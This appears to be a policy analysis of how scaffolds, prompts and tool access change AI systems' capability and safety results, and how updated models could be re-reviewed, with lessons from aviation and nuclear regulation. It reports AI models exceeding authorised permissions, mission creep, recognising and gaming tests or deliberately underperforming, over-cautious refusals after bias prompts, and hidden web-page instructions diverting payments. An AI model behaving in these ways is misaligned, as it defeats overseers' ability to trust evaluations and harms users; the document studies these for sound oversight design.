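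| Effort setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made a difference of up to 45 points in the standard setup but only about 3 in the adapted one. A reviewer who tested only one setup would misjudge how much effort matters in the other. Because changes outside the weights can interact in this way, testing them one at a time may give the wrong answer about their combined effect.

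The better setup was also cheaper, at $17,332 for the adapted run at maximum effort compared with $26,098 for the standard one. LATS improved GPT-3.5's results at 80 times the cost, which might have deterred some users, but cost is no reason to avoid Astra's better memory.

Other models show the same effect. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, Sol beat Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.16%. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, then ran Opus 5 in its own scaffold and got 99.95%. ARC Prize keeps its official games private, so Strands probably used the public ones, and the two Opus 5 scores may not be strictly comparable. Even so, the large improvement came from new software around the model, with no change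 to its weights.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower Astra score as the more revealing one ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, since each gets the same interface. But a release gate has to account for what customers and attackers will be able to do, and they will use the memory if it helps them.

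Tools can also let a model build more of its own scaffold. In another experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra an isolated computer where it could run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one to handle combat and another to predict where the guards would walk. A company that approves a code tool also approves whatever programs the model later writes with it, which no reviewer can list in advance.

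### Safety scores in four configurations

If a scaffold can raise a capability score by 30 points or more, it might also undo a model's good behaviour. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered the same questions in four configurations. In the first, it received a question and replied directly. The others were:

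- **ReAct**, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a notepad and a text search limited to the question itself.
- **Multi-agent**, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce**, in which the model splits a question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines the answers.

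The questions came from four sets, which test for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and the ability to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers, 2,000 in all, came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro although Gringras had requested Gemini 3 Pro.

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat a configuration as equivalent to direct use if its effect was clearly within two percentage points in either direction.

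| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct use (95% interval) | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) | No |

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Much of that increase came from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which of two neighbours stole a bicycle, and the correct option is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Map-reduce might have a separate worker look for evidence against each neighbour, without showing either worker that option. The last call includes the full question again, but it also includes the workers' answers, which may point to one of the neighbours.

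Gringras tested this explanation by giving the options back to every worker, using 200 questions on bias and truthfulness and five of the models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 once the workers could see the options, recovering about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. Together, the five models recovered 103 of the 173 safe answers they had lost, or about 60%. The remaining loss could have several causes, because the new instructions also told the workers to take the options into account.

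A separate experiment compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. In the open-ended version, the share of non-sycophantic answers was 19.6 points higher and models scored 4.8 points higher on bias. Gringras scored one version with a fixed answer key and the other with an AI judge, so the scoring may explain part of these gaps. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier online account of the study, reports that government testers had similar trouble when the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same maths test on the same model and got different results, which they traced to token limits and the way their software read the answers.

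The averages also hide large differences between models. The multi-agent scaffold passed on average but moved three of the six models by more than two points, lowering the safety scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral by 3.9 points each and raising Llama 4's by 3.8. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, and nobody could have predicted both results from a description of the scaffold.

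The description may not even identify the scaffold. On 50 bias questions, Gringras's version of map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by only 4 points. In that version, the workers also saw the original question. If a company recorded only "map-reduce", a reviewer couldn't tell which version the company was using.

The good result for ReAct is weak evidence about agents that act in the world. The model had no web access and nothing it could damage, and only about a quarter of the ReAct records contain a tool call. The tests also measured answers to questions, while concerns about agents are mostly about their actions. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and acknowledges that this could have favoured that model. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points.

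### What a few sentences in a prompt can do

Gringras also kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions. With neutral instructions, no model's score on the bias questions moved by more than four points. Instructions to review the answer aggressively for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral. This was mostly because the models became too cautious and said the text didn't give the answer when it did. Similar instructions about common misconceptions raised every model's truthfulness score, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama 4. An engineer who adds "check carefully for bias" to a prompt may therefore make the product less accurate.

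Twice in 2025, a prompt quickly caused a public failure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 14 May its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation early that morning, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

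On the night of 7 July, xAI changed code that ran before the model received a user's post. The change brought back old instructions, including a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were active for about 16 hours. xAI apologised, removed them, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

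An approval that covered only Grok's weights would have stayed valid during both incidents. A rule requiring review when a model gains new tools or permissions would also have missed them, because Grok gained neither. The May reforms were sensible, but they mostly covered employees' edits to the prompt, and in July the instructions arrived through other code. A stronger check would record the complete text that reaches the model, including anything software adds, and run a short set of tests whenever the instructions that stay the same between requests are changed. A few hundred test posts, some of them hostile, would probably have exposed the July problem in much less than 16 hours.

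### A chat model with a browser and a payment account

There are three main ways to deal with changes outside the weights. Reviewers can test a model with strong scaffolds from the start and leave a safety margin for better ones developed later. They can review it again when someone adds tools, permissions or autonomy. Or the law can make whoever builds the system responsible for it.

Suppose a furniture retailer builds a buying agent on Larch, which its developer has reviewed only as a chat assistant. The agent has a browser and a payment account, and each job lasts a week. It finds suppliers, compares prices, places orders and follows up on late deliveries. Three things could now go wrong that couldn't in a chat window. A web page could contain hidden instructions to send money to a thief. Larch could pay a bill on Friday after losing track of a spending rule it received on Monday. And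 it could try to break through a login page that blocks its way.

### Testing with strong scaffolds and adding a margin

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI accepts that scaffolds improve, and treats a single measurement of a model's capabilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It adds safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It defines its highest level of cyber risk in terms of a model with tools. Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar "safety buffer", under which protective measures start before a model reaches the level that looks dangerous.

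For the retailer's agent, this approach deals best with the login page. If Larch's developer had tested the model with a browser, code tools and a good memory, it would have known before release whether Larch could break into a website. It could then have added safeguards for every customer, including those who would never disclose what they were building. These safeguards matter most against criminals, because they won't submit a new scaffold for review.

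The size of the margin is harder to justify. Suppose Larch would become dangerous if it were as capable as a model trained with 30 times its compute. A margin that allowed for a tenfold gain from scaffolds could be too small, because two separate improvements worth a factor of six each would give a 36-fold gain if they multiplied. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers often combine improvements successfully, but couldn't say how large the total gain might become.

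A margin in percentage points could fall even further short. If reviewers had added a generous 30 points to Opus 5's official 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, they would have planned for a score of about 60%, but the Strands team got 99.95% with its own scaffold. Reviewers would do better to build the strongest scaffold available at the time of the test and use the margin only for later progress.

A capability margin does not help with payments either, because Larch already knows how to fill in a payment form. The concern is whether it pays the right people, and in Gringras's study the behaviour of different models moved in opposite directions in the same scaffold.

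### Reviewing again when the system gains new powers

A rule requiring another review for new tools, permissions or autonomy would cover all three of the retailer's changes. A company could write such a rule into its framework, since the EU code lists affordances and inference compute as possible triggers for a check. OpenAI's example of when it would update a Model Report is less suitable because it mentions the model's use and integrations into OpenAI's own systems. A customer's payment account would therefore count only as a new use.

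The review could test the system that the retailer plans to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a useful kind of test, in which testers give a model a difficult or impossible task and check whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. For Larch, testers could set up a shop that demands advance payment to an unknown account, or a supplier whose website is closed to outsiders.

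Long jobs make the review slower. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, and a week-long job is about 250 times as long. Good behaviour for 40 minutes doesn't show that Larch will still follow its instructions after its scaffold has summarised them several times. Mowshowitz found that mission creep was common with GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that scored so well on OpenAI's test.

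If the reviewers want 95% confidence that fewer than one job in 20 ends in an unauthorised payment, they need 59 jobs without one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. They can run all 59 at once, but the jobs still take a week unless the testers can speed up the suppliers' replies as well as the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, which would have been too short for even one week-long job.

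Autonomy also increases gradually, so the rule needs a numerical threshold. If a review were required each time the permitted working time doubled, a system that went from one-hour jobs to week-long ones in small steps would need seven reviews. If one were required at every tenfold increase, it would need two. Payment limits raise the same question, but their effect is easier to see. Raising the limit from $500 to $50,000 makes the worst possible single payment 100 times as large, even if Larch behaves as before.

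The developer may not know that any of this has happened. When customers use Larch through the developer's servers, their software usually sends the model a description of each tool, so the developer could notice one called "send payment" but couldn't tell from this how much money is in the account. The developer sees nothing if the retailer runs a downloaded copy.

### Making the builder responsible

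The retailer knows things about the deployment that the developer doesn't, because it chose the account, the spending limit and the length of the jobs, and can change all three. It can set the limit in the payment software, where a confused or manipulated model can't override it, and require a person to approve the first payment to any new supplier. It would also lose its own money if the agent overpaid, so it has good reason to be careful.

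But the retailer has little reason to check for harm to other people. It will probably test whether the agent orders the right chairs, and may never check whether Larch tries to break into a supplier's website. Buying furniture isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, so the Act wouldn't require a conformity assessment. Even a conscientious retailer would need information from Larch's developer, including which scaffolds it tested, how often instructions hidden on web pages succeeded, and when the model will next change.

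Responsibility can also be divided. If the retailer used an open-source scaffold such as the one from Strands, three organisations would have supplied parts of the agent. A failure might come from the way the scaffold shortened Larch's notes, which neither the retailer nor the model's developer designed. Only the company that deploys the system can see all the parts together, so it makes sense to require that company to test the combination. The others would still have to tell it what their parts can't do safely.

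| Treatment | Browser | Payment account | Week-long jobs | A prompt change like Grok's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scaffolds and a margin | Covers dangerous capabilities if testers used a browser | Shows little about a particular account or limit | Covers them only if the tests ran that long | Misses it |
| Review after new powers | Catches the change if the reviewer learns of it | Catches it, and can examine the limit | Catches it if the rule sets a duration | Misses it, unless the rule also covers prompts |
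| Duty on the builder | Depends on what the developer discloses | Works well, because the builder sets the limit | The builder can run trial jobs | Catches it if the builder checks what reaches the model |

Larch's developer and the retailer should divide the testing. The developer should test the model with a browser, code tools and long memory before release, because a capable attacker could misuse it even if no honest customer builds an agent. The retailer should test the payments and the week-long jobs, and start with a low limit and human approval. It should test again before raising the limit or removing the approval requirement, and whenever the developer replaces the underlying model.

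## Shorter reviews for a changed version

Larch's developer would have needed 60 weeks of full reviews to cover one year's changes. A shorter review tests only what a change could have affected and compares the results with those of a reference version, an earlier version that reviewers assessed in full. For everything else, it relies on the findings from that full review, and much of the work is checking that they still hold.

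### Reviewing Larch 1.1

Suppose the developer trains Larch further to follow long instructions better, and calls the result Larch 1.1. The system prompt, tools, filters and customers stay the same.

The engineers begin by writing down what they changed and what they left alone, including any new training data and reward signals. The rest of the review depends on this description, so an omission can do as much harm as the code that changed Grok's instructions. The description should also cover changes that other people make. An early version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for developers to adapt, has the developer reassess a model partly or completely when companies build it into products differently or people use it in ways the first assessment didn't consider. Changes to the system's design or computing environment can also lead to a reassessment.

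The next kind of review is a light-touch evaluation, which is mostly automated. Before deployment, OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations and sets score thresholds in advance to flag models that may have become dangerous. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high one doesn't prove that the model has it, so OpenAI then gathers evidence that takes longer to produce, such as expert attacks on the model and outside testing. It makes sense to set the thresholds low, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing, while missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm.

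The testers should run Larch 1.1 and the reference version on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and effort setting. An old score may not be comparable. At maximum effort, a different setup alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points.

The table shows how the review might go. The limits in it are invented, but the developer should set its own limits before seeing any results, because afterwards it could easily dismiss an unwelcome six-point gain as noise.

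| Finding from the full assessment | Could the update affect it? | Check on Larch 1.1 | What leads to a fuller review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch can't carry out an attack | Yes, because attacks involve long series of steps | Automated hacking tasks for both versions | A gain of more than 5 points |
| Larch refuses nearly every request for help with biological weapons | Yes, because the weights changed | 2,400 harmful requests to each version | Failure to rule out a rate one point worse |
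| Filters catch most of what refusals miss | Slightly, because the same filters will read differently worded answers | A sample of harmful answers from both versions | A clear fall in the share caught |
| The company can find and close abusive accounts | No | None | A change to logging or account checks |

If Larch 1.1 crosses a limit, the developer can widen the review in stages. A jump in hacking skill calls for expert cyber testing with strong tools, but it doesn't invalidate the finding about closing accounts. If the experts then conclude that Larch 1.1 can carry out an attack, the original case for release no longer holds and the developer has to do a full assessment.

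### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The EU code formalizes this comparison. Samwald and colleagues set conditions for a "safe reference model" and for a "similarly safe or safer" model, and a developer applies them to one systemic risk at a time. Larch 1.1 could therefore qualify as similarly safe or safer for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyber attacks.

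A safe reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its report. A model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can also qualify, even if it never went through that assessment. The developer must know the reference model well, which the code assumes for the developer's own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

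For the new model to qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer can disregard small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably materially increase the risk. OpenAI's explanation for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 would not have been enough, because it covered only the model's intelligence and ways of interacting with it.

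The benchmark condition suits small or cheap models better than new flagships, which developers build to score higher. Even an equally capable model could have trouble meeting it, because by chance it would score higher than the old model on about half of the benchmarks. With ten independent benchmarks, it would score no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. If the developer allows two standard errors for chance, an equal model passes all ten about 79% of the time, but so will some models that are slightly better. The code also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which makes the condition stricter. It gives no number for this margin or for the allowance for chance.

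A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. It may also be exempt from the published summaries that other models need, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is long enough for a company that releases a new version every six weeks to release four more.

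METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025, August version) turns these conditions into a company policy. For a similarly safe model, the company may run lighter tests, cut back outside evaluation and monitoring, and simplify its reports. It must still fully assess any risk for which the model doesn't qualify, watch for unexpected behaviour, and record why it thought the model was similar enough. Under the policy, the company also runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before it gives a model new tools or opens it to new teams. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would double in just under four months.

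The November version adds a full assessment of the company's most capable models every six months, subject to the code's exceptions. METR warns in that version that it doesn't believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a developer that adopts the text unchanged can't cite METR's approval.

METR's early version, written for the code's third draft, used the idea of a "safely derived model" instead. A developer could skip some or all of the assessment if it made only minor modifications to an assessed model and the reasons for accepting the original's risk clearly applied to the new one. Checking whether those reasons still apply is a good test, but the size of a modification is a poor guide to whether they do. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a very minor modification, could destroy a model's refusals. The final code compares the models' scores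 and characteristics, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing such a change.

### Safety cases that change with the system

To reuse a finding, reviewers need to know which parts of the original argument depended on it. A safety case can record this. The UK's AI Security Institute describes engineers consulting a safety case when deciding whether to fine-tune a model to refuse requests about robbing a bank. After someone posts a jailbreak online, an incident team could use the safety case from the model's release to judge whether the existing safeguards are enough.

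But a safety case written at release gradually goes out of date. *Dynamic* safety cases, which engineers update as a system runs, come from older work on other kinds of system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues, who wanted engineers to keep recalculating their confidence in a system's safety throughout its life. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a related method for autonomous systems, in which software monitors for departures from the designers' assumptions.

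Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI in 2024 and demonstrated it on an argument about cyber attacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 proposal as a partly automated system for revising a safety case. It links claims to the current state of the AI system through "checkable safety arguments" and "safety performance indicators", which are measurements tied to particular claims. For Larch, one claim might be that it has no web access, which software could check against the live configuration every hour. Another might be that fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests get through, with a weekly sample of traffic as the indicator. If someone switched on a browser or the sample went over the limit, the revision system would mark every conclusion that relied on the affected claim.

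Another method in this literature updates the estimated probability of failure as results come in from real use. Suppose Larch had no failures in 3,000 tests before release. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the best estimate after them is about 0.03%. Staff then check 10,000 harmful requests from real users and find 15 failures, which raises the estimate to 0.12%, above the limit, although nobody has changed Larch. The method works less well after an update, because the 13,000 results came from the old weights. The developer has to decide how much to count them, and if it counts them all in full, a bad new version could run for weeks before the estimate rose noticeably.

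Lee and colleagues propose four kinds of support for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U": the developer followed a formal procedure for changes, the new version shows no statistically significant decline, the indicators stay within limits set in advance, and a record shows who approved the revised case. The developer can't start gathering this support on time if a supplier changes the underlying model without notice, as could happen to Utah's acne service.

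OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Even a modest safety case is useful. It could combine the list of conditions that the EU code already requires in a Model Report with the test that supports each claim.

### How many trials a comparison needs

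Under the proposal that a new version should show no statistically significant decline, a small test could let a much worse version pass. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to each version, and the reference version fails twice and the new one six times. That difference wouldn't be statistically significant by standard tests, so the new version would pass despite failing three times as often. A developer could get almost any update through by testing it with few requests.

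A non-inferiority test avoids this by making the developer show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin. Lee and colleagues use one elsewhere in their paper, for systems that reviewers can judge only by comparison. If both versions really fail at the same rate *p*, and the margin is *δ*, the number of trials for each version is about

**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²**

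The 1.645 gives a version that is worse by the full margin at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives an equally good version an 80% chance. With a failure rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, each version needs about 2,400 trials. Reducing the margin to half a point quadruples that to about 9,700.

The developer may need fewer requests if both versions answer the same ones. Two systems that each fail on 2% of requests, and whose failures are unrelated, would have different outcomes on about 3.9% of requests. If the old and new versions of Larch have different outcomes on only 2%, about 1,240 shared requests are enough.

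The margin can't be derived from the statistics. A margin of one percentage point would let a version that fails 3% of the time replace one that fails 2% of the time, which is 50% more failures. If criminals sent Larch a million harmful requests a year, 10,000 more would succeed. For requests about biological weapons, a developer would probably want a fixed ceiling on the failure rate as well as a comparison with the earlier version.

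To show that a failure rate is below a ceiling, testers can look for a long run without failures. After *n* independent trials with none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

**3 ÷ n**

This is a shortcut for the calculation used for Utah's acne prescriptions. Showing that Larch fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. A system that meets the limit can still fail this test. If Larch's true failure rate were 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

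Whether 3,000 trials count as light-touch depends on what each one involves. Software can send 3,000 short requests and grade the answers in an afternoon. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need 250 hours. OpenAI reported 40 minutes per task for Astra's computer use. At that rate, 3,000 tasks would take 2,000 hours, or 20 hours with 100 copies running at once.

The trials must also be independent, and those in a test set often aren't. Suppose a team writes 30 harmful requests and has a model rephrase each one 100 times. If results within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,000 trials carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. The upper bound after a run with no failures is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

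### Which earlier version to compare with

Suppose a developer does a full assessment whenever an update scores more than 10% higher than the previous version. It then makes five updates, each scoring 8% higher than the last.

| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the version last assessed in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
| 4 | 8% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 47% |

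No update reaches the trigger, yet the fifth version is 47% better than the only version anyone fully assessed. If the developer had compared each update with the last fully assessed version, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy, it would have done full assessments after the second and fourth updates.

The EU code seems to prevent this kind of drift. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. On the natural reading, a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled Larch can't become the reference for the next model. The AI Office should reject any developer's argument that a reduced assessment counts as complete for a model that qualifies for one, because accepting it would allow the series of updates in the table.

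Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for safety and accuracy. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update could pass if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

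In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update could pass when compared with the one before, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. If 20 such updates passed in a row, each measure would fall by 12.5 points. Drug researchers call this decline "bio-creep", and it happened consistently when the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version.

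Comparing every update with the original doesn't always work either. In another simulation, the software improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. By then, the original was such an easy standard that the regulator approved nearly every update, and performance swung widely. Comparing updates with the latest version gave the best average performance in that simulation, so no single reference version suits every pattern of change.

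Feng and colleagues propose comparing an update with all the versions approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. Their method also limits how many wrong approvals build up over a long series of tests. Without that limit, a developer that submitted 20 unacceptable versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. In the simulations, the stricter policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

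For Larch, this would mean keeping several old versions able to run, which costs little compared with training a new one. The developer should test for increases in dangerous skills since the last full assessment, and for declines in refusals compared with every approved version.

The proposal assumes that the patients stay much the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses cases in which they don't, because earlier methods lose their guarantees when the data shift. The requests that criminals send to Larch will certainly shift, since people keep inventing jailbreaks. Testers can run the old and new versions on this month's jailbreaks, but both may fail half of them. Larch 1.1 would then be no worse than the reference version, but neither would be safe to sell. The review therefore needs an absolute limit as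 well as a comparison, and if the reference version does badly, its approval should be reopened too.

### What a comparison can miss

A benchmark stops being useful for comparisons once models get nearly everything right. If the reference version scores 98%, even a far more capable successor can gain only two points, which would probably fall within the margin of error. Under the code, developers must use benchmarks that are at least state of the art, so they should replace one on which both versions score near the maximum. They then have to run the reference version on the new benchmark too. Comparing error rates also helps, since a rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures.

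Less obviously, comparing test results can also mislead when one version recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose two versions of Larch both misbehave in 4% of tasks when they don't suspect a test and never misbehave when they do. The reference version recognises a quarter of the tests, so it misbehaves in 3% of them. Larch 1.1 recognises three quarters, so it misbehaves in 1%. The new version misbehaves a third as often in testing, although the two would behave identically in real use.

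It is no longer unusual for a model to understand, if prompted, that it is being evaluated. OpenAI gives this as an example of what a model at its lowest level of loss-of-control risk can do. In a full assessment under the code, developers must use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by deliberately doing badly. This requirement exempts light-touch checks, but it appears to cover the benchmarks for a "similarly safe" comparison, which is one reason not to replace the comparison with a light-touch check.

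Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real work, as OpenAI does before staff use a new model. Testers who can read a model's written reasoning can also count how often each version mentions being in a test. If Larch 1.1 does so three times as often as the earlier version, its better score means little. A low count is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

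Neither remedy helps when a change affects behaviour that no test measures. OpenAI could have compared the flattering GPT-4o update with the previous version on every test it used to decide on the launch and still have missed the flattery. Lee and colleagues argue that developers discover many of an AI system's hazards only through tests that resemble real deployment, so a safety case should include a continuing search for new hazards. In METR's early text, that search includes open-ended testing by security researchers, academics and people from affected communities. For a minor update, a few experienced testers could spend a day with both versions without knowing which is new. If one version seems odd to them, the developer should investigate, even if every test score is acceptable.

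OpenAI considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand for many kinds of harmful manipulation, such as running influence campaigns. A short review of Larch 1.1 would have few test scores to compare for that risk, so the developer should have monitoring in place before releasing the update.

A developer can also check the short review by fully assessing a random sample of the versions it cleared. If staff chose the sample, they would pick the updates they already had doubts about. The sample also has to be fairly large. If ten full assessments found no serious problem that the short reviews had missed, as many as 26% of the cleared versions could still have one.

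## How aviation, nuclear power and medical devices handle changes

In the review of Larch 1.1, the developer described its own change and set its own limits. Companies that make aircraft, run reactors or sell medical devices also classify many of their own changes, but a regulator sets the test and can punish a company that misapplies it. These industries have had decades to learn where such tests fail.

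### Aircraft: which rules a changed design must meet

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the federal regulations (eCFR), defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change as major. Manufacturers can get minor changes approved under a method the FAA accepts, without first sending it their data. For a major change, they must give the FAA their data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the regulations, and certify that compliance.

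Safety regulations tend to get stricter, so it matters which version of them a changed design has to meet. Under the changed product rule, section 21.101, a change must normally meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies for its approval, however old the original design is. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains that the agency was responding to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. AI developers now release models in much the same way. Without such a rule, a changed model can be treated as an old one. The EU's later deadline for older models, for example, appears to cover retrained versions too.

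The manufacturer can use older regulations if the FAA finds that the change isn't "significant", for parts that the change doesn't affect, or where the newer regulations would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft doesn't keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones, which makes it harder to avoid the newer regulations by splitting a large redesign into small steps.

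FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says that a manufacturer making a significant change to an aircraft has to evaluate the change and its effects, but need not recertify the entire product. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the aircraft needs a new type certificate only if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again. This test is partly circular, like the definition in the draft FRONTIER Act, because the FAA has to judge how much investigation a change needs before it knows which procedure applies.

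### How a late change to the 737 MAX escaped full review

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered its handling in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

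In Boeing's first design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when the plane had both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

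The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two MAX flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA then grounded the MAX until November 2020.

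The changed product rule compares a proposed aircraft with the one already certified. The Boeing 737 MAX went through that comparison, but Boeing made the MCAS flight-control software more powerful during the review, and not everyone relying on the earlier description found out. An AI review can go wrong in the same way if the developer changes the system during testing. The developer should either freeze the configuration until testing ends or report every change to everyone whose findings depend on it.

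Congress addressed this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. Under the act, the FAA must also require a safety assessment of each significant design change to a large aircraft, and have manufacturers update it after later significant changes. The assessment must cover effects on the whole aircraft and account for realistic pilot reaction times. The act also gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and the agency must check assumptions about human behaviour before delegating decisions on new critical features.

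The act also called for a review of how the FAA handles amended certificates. But the changed product rule appears largely unchanged since before the crashes. The eCFR text for August 2026 lists only one amendment since the act, made in February 2024 by a rule on fuel efficiency.

### Nuclear reactors: eight reasons to ask permission

A US reactor's licence relies on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents its designers considered, and the calculations showing that it can withstand them. Under section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations, the operator can change the plant or its procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change doesn't require new technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. The operator itself determines whether a change meets these criteria (NRC, 1997).

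Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent.
2. Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely.
3. Make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse.
4. Make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse.
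5. Create the possibility of a different type of accident.
6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material.
8. Depart from a method of calculation that the safety analysis used.

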